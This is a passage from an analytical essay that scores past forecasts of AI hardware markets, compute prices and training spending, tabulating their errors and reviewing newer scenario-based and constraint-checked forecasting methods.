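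Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* projected that by 2030 a single developer could have about 100 million H100-equivalents for training, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. It is too early to score this projection. To reach 100 million by the end of 2030, OpenAI would have to increase its computing capacity 2.3-fold a year from its 2025 level and use all of it for training. Its capacity grew much faster than that in 2025, but it also needs a large share of its chips to serve customers. Reaching 20 million would require only about a 1.64-fold increase a year.

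### What the errors have in common

The table collects the main scores. The AMD figures for 2025 are the interpolated ones.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Score | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2018: AI chip sales in 2025 | $67 billion | $220 billion | 3.3 | Spending |
| AMD, June 2023: accelerator sales in 2025 | $67 billion | $220 billion | 3.3 | Spending |
| AMD, December 2023: the same | $134 billion | $220 billion | 1.6 | Spending |
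| Analysts, May 2023: Nvidia's next quarter | $7.2 billion | $13.5 billion | 1.9 | Quantity |
| Groq: its revenue in 2025 | Over $2 billion | $0.5 billion (lowered target) | Under 0.25 | Supplier |
| Graphcore, 2022: Good computer by 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Supplier |
| Cotra, 2020: operations per dollar in 2025 | 0.4 quintillion | 0.9–4.9 quintillion | 2–12 | Price |
| Cotra, 2022: the same | 3.8 quintillion | 0.9–4.9 quintillion | 0.2–1.3 | Price |
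| Cotra, 2020: largest training run by 2025 | $1 billion | $0.2–0.6 billion | 0.2–0.6 | Spending |
| Superforecasters, 2022: largest training run by 2024 | $35 million | $100–230 million | 3–7 | Spending |
| Romeo Dean, 2025: world total at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 15 million | 0.8 | Quantity |
| Romeo Dean, 2025: power for AI in 2025 | 15 GW | 20–30 GW | 1.3–2 | Energy efficiency |

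Forecasters generally did worse on growth in spending than on progress in chips. Cotra's forecast rate of improvement per dollar was close to the measured rate, while McKinsey's forecast growth rate for the market was about half the actual rate. Progress in chips should be easier to forecast, because chip designers publish their plans years ahead and depend on factories that improve fairly steadily. Spending depends on the boards of a few companies, which can double a budget in a year if a product sells.

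Many of the forecasters also misjudged the present. AMD raised its estimate of the current year's market by half, Cotra started from a price that large buyers didn't pay, and the superforecasters used old data. Romeo Dean probably started with too many chips. A wrong starting point affects every later year of a forecast. Forecasters can often correct it by checking current prices and sales, which is much easier than predicting growth.

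Forecasts of the whole market were too low, while startups' forecasts for themselves were too high. Both errors would make a forecaster overestimate new companies' share of the market. Forecasters also erred in opposite directions on the same quantity, with Cotra overestimating the cost of the largest training run and the superforecasters underestimating it.

None of these forecasts picked a winning startup. Romeo Dean predicted suppliers most accurately, by assuming the existing leaders would stay ahead. He put Nvidia's share at about 60% in 2023 and 2024, with Google holding most of the rest, and used Nvidia's chips as a proxy for the whole market. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's share was about 65% and Google's was about 22%.

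A startup's valuation is a kind of forecast, made by investors who had more reason than anyone to get it right. Graphcore sold for only about a fifth of its 2020 valuation. Cotra thought some new kind of hardware, such as optical chips, would eventually make computing much cheaper, but the gains since then have come mostly from Nvidia and Google. She also expected a one-time sixfold gain from adapting chips to deep learning, including a factor of two from 8-bit arithmetic that GPUs have since delivered.

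### How much so few forecasts can show

People who choose old forecasts after seeing the outcome are likely to remember the spectacular misses. The choice of definition also matters, as the range of 2 to 12 for Cotra's price shows. Nearly all of these forecasts cover the boom that followed ChatGPT, so checking them tests the methods against little more than one event. If demand had disappointed after 2022, McKinsey's $67 billion might look too high, and the same methods would seem biased in the other direction.

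It is a better test to fix the questions in advance, as State of AI Report does. This annual review of the field has published about ten dated predictions each year and graded them the next. It graded 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The predictions concern AI in general, not hardware specifically, and the grades don't show how far off a predicted quantity was.

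The survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* collected numerical forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project, participants underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue for 2025 by about a factor of two, even after seeing two years of the boom. They overestimated progress on a standard programming test, expecting a score of 88% when the best was 81%. The revenue error is better evidence of a bias in predicting spending than the old market forecasts are, although it covers only one year.

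### How current forecasters respond

Some forecasters now publish several scenarios instead of a single projection. To estimate how many large models companies will train, Epoch AI varied investment in the largest training run, the number of new models each year, and how many of them come close to the largest in size. Its conservative scenario has about 10 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and its aggressive one has about 80. These scenarios show which assumption matters most, but they do not include the probability of each outcome.

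In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) separately forecasts the demand for AI systems with human-like traits and the supply of chips to run them. He trusts current trends until about 2030, but his 95% range for the decades after that spans several orders of magnitude. Such a wide range is of little use for planning a data centre, but it reflects long-term uncertainty better than Cotra's single halving time, which she applied until 2100.

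Other forecasts check growth against physical limits. Europe 2031 started from an AI Futures Project forecast of 435 gigawatts of AI computing in 2030 and lowered it to about 370 gigawatts in 2031. It forecasts that annual growth will slow from 3.4-fold in the past and 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. To check whether that many chips could be made, it estimates the output of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. About 700 machines could in theory produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards. If half the machines' time went to AI, 390 to 430 gigawatts would be possible, just above the forecast. The check rules out much faster growth, but it doesn't show that buyers will pay for 370 gigawatts.

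Market researchers have begun to forecast demand for training and inference separately. S&P Global (2026) expects revenue from inference infrastructure to grow 39% a year, from $101 billion in 2025 to $532 billion in 2030, and revenue from training infrastructure to grow 21% a year, from $127 billion to $336 billion. When the forecast misses, readers will be able to see which part was wrong, which they could not have done with McKinsey's single total.

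Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separate price from spending. They take OpenAI's own forecast of its computing budget to 2030 and assume that operations per dollar keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. From the resulting compute they forecast the time horizon of AI agents, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent completes with a given reliability:

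*future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)*

In the model, OpenAI's budget grows more slowly after about 2028, and agents reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if compute had kept growing at the old rate. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. The model assumes that AI systems will not speed up research enough to make up for the slower growth in compute. It also depends on one company's plans. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

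With separate terms for price and spending, a forecaster can also give each its own range and combine them. Suppose spending could be three times higher or lower than expected, and operations per dollar twice as high or low. If the two errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale:

*combined factor = e^√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 3.7*

The range for total compute is then a factor of 3.7 either way, less than the factor of 6 from multiplying the two worst cases. But the errors may not be independent. When buyers unexpectedly spend much more, chips become scarce and Nvidia can keep its prices high, so each dollar buys less compute than it otherwise would. The two errors then partly offset each other, and the range is narrower. If a sudden fall in prices led customers to spend more, the errors would reinforce each other and the range would be wider.
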